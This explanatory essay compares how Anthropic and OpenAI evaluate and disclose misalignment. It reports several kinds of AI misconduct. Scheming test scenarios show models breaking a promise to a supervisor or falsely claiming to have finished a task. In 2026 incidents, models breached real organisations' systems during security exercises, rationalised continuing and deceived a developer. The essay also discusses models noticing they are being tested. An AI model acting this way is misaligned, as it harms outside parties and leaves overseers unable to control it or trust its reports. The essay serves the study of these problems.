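Anthropic tested for sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. It found some sycophancy in every model, including its own, except o3. A customer who had read only Anthropic's May report of no *serious* sycophancy would probably have expected a better result, though the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment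 tests* (2025) reported that the tests found no serious misalignment in any model but raised clear concerns about several. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, while o3 was the most robust.

OpenAI tested whether models obeyed the right instructions and resisted jailbreaks, and whether they stated falsehoods or schemed. The scheming tests used 13 scenarios designed with Apollo Research. In one, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that using it would bring a much better outcome. In another, the model gets an impossible programming task and can either admit defeat or claim to have finished.

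OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model and averaged the rates. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before acting than when it didn't, and o4-mini did similarly poorly. OpenAI found "almost no difference between providers", and each company had a model that did well and one that did poorly.

An average over so few scenarios can mislead. For example, a model that schemes in 65% of runs of one scenario and never in the other twelve has the same 5% average as a model that schemes in 5% of runs of all thirteen, although the first has one serious weakness and the second has a slight general tendency to scheme. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model never or only rarely schemed.

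The scenarios may also have been harder for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's, because OpenAI had developed nearly all of them by searching for failures in its own smaller reasoning models. A tie could therefore hide a small advantage for OpenAI. The company warned that the scenarios were artificial stress cases and that its results did not represent typical use.

The results on factual questions also make a single ranking hard to defend. Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one set of tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often, so they gave more correct answers and more false ones. The more cautious models might suit someone asking about a drug dose better than someone preparing for a pub quiz.

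In a larger study that Anthropic described, researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, and again this included models from the same company. Team structure can hardly explain a difference between two models made by the same teams.

### Failures outside the laboratory

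Constructed tests gave the companies a chance to find faults before anyone was harmed, but in 2026 several companies found that their tests had harmed outsiders.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security exercises. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left them connected.

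Anthropic first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in an alignment assessment that September. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, from points in the records with different evidence in front of it. If the model had acted only because it thought its targets were simulated, clearer signs of a real system should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

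The company concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. It did not think they had aims of their own. They worked alone, stuck to the exercise and did not try to hide what they had done. On this account, the incidents were misalignment but not scheming.

Anthropic's structure had not prevented this. Its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", although it had seen milder forms of both faults. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality. METR's outside evaluation that June was unlikely to catch the problem, because it ran Mythos 5 on 38 difficult software tasks to estimate its capabilities (METR, 2026). Like OpenAI with sycophancy, Anthropic knew of the fault in general but had no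 test for the form it took.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so their lower rate may be weak evidence of how they would behave on the real internet.

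The British government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, including deceiving a real software developer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because the models noticed the test.

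Google and Meta also confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express and CNN reported. By September, all three laboratories compared here had experienced a broadly similar incident, whatever their structure.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is much more ambitious than anything OpenAI published about misalignment in 2023. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low". The *Risk Report* supports the rating with eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone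 unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from other misalignment.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

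This is weak praise for the company that had done the most to involve alignment researchers in assessing its products. The reassurance rested mainly on limited capabilities, as it had in OpenAI's 2023 framework. According to METR (2026), the main concern in March about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 had been the model's awareness of being tested, which also complicated OpenAI's anti-scheming study.

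Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR separately agreed to investigate the cybersecurity incidents with much wider access to records and staff.

### Comparing companies that search differently

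The number of published failures is a poor measure of safety because it depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the four incidents. The company later scanned roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had stopped after the first scan, it would have reported three incidents, and a company that never looked might have reported none.

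Anthropic also volunteered other unflattering facts. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among its topics training directly on misaligned behaviour and running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz credited the company with disclosing alarming things it didn't have to, provided it hadn't left out anything worse. Anthropic was less forthcoming about the cause of the security incidents. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) complained that the company had told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, in a letter it later walked back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

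Other differences also make the laboratories hard to compare. ChatGPT had a huge general audience and OpenAI trained on its users' approval, so OpenAI had unusual opportunities to create and discover flattery. Leike and Kirchner also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. If Anthropic's alignment work is better, that may be partly due to people OpenAI recruited and failed to keep.

Luck may explain part of the remaining difference. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and planned to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. Benton had strong views about the industry, but he had also worked on one of these safety teams.

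The comparison can't isolate the effect of team structure because it covers only three companies, which differ in many other ways. Anthropic kept alignment researchers close to its products and still missed important misbehaviour before release, which suggests that doing the same would not have been enough for OpenAI to avoid serious failures. A more modest argument for keeping them close is that Anthropic had people who could re-examine the incidents it had first attributed to a faulty connection and identify them as misalignment.

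A fairer comparison would need one evaluator to examine every company in the same way. METR began this work in early 2026 with a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study covered a single month and was not designed to compare how the companies organise their safety teams.
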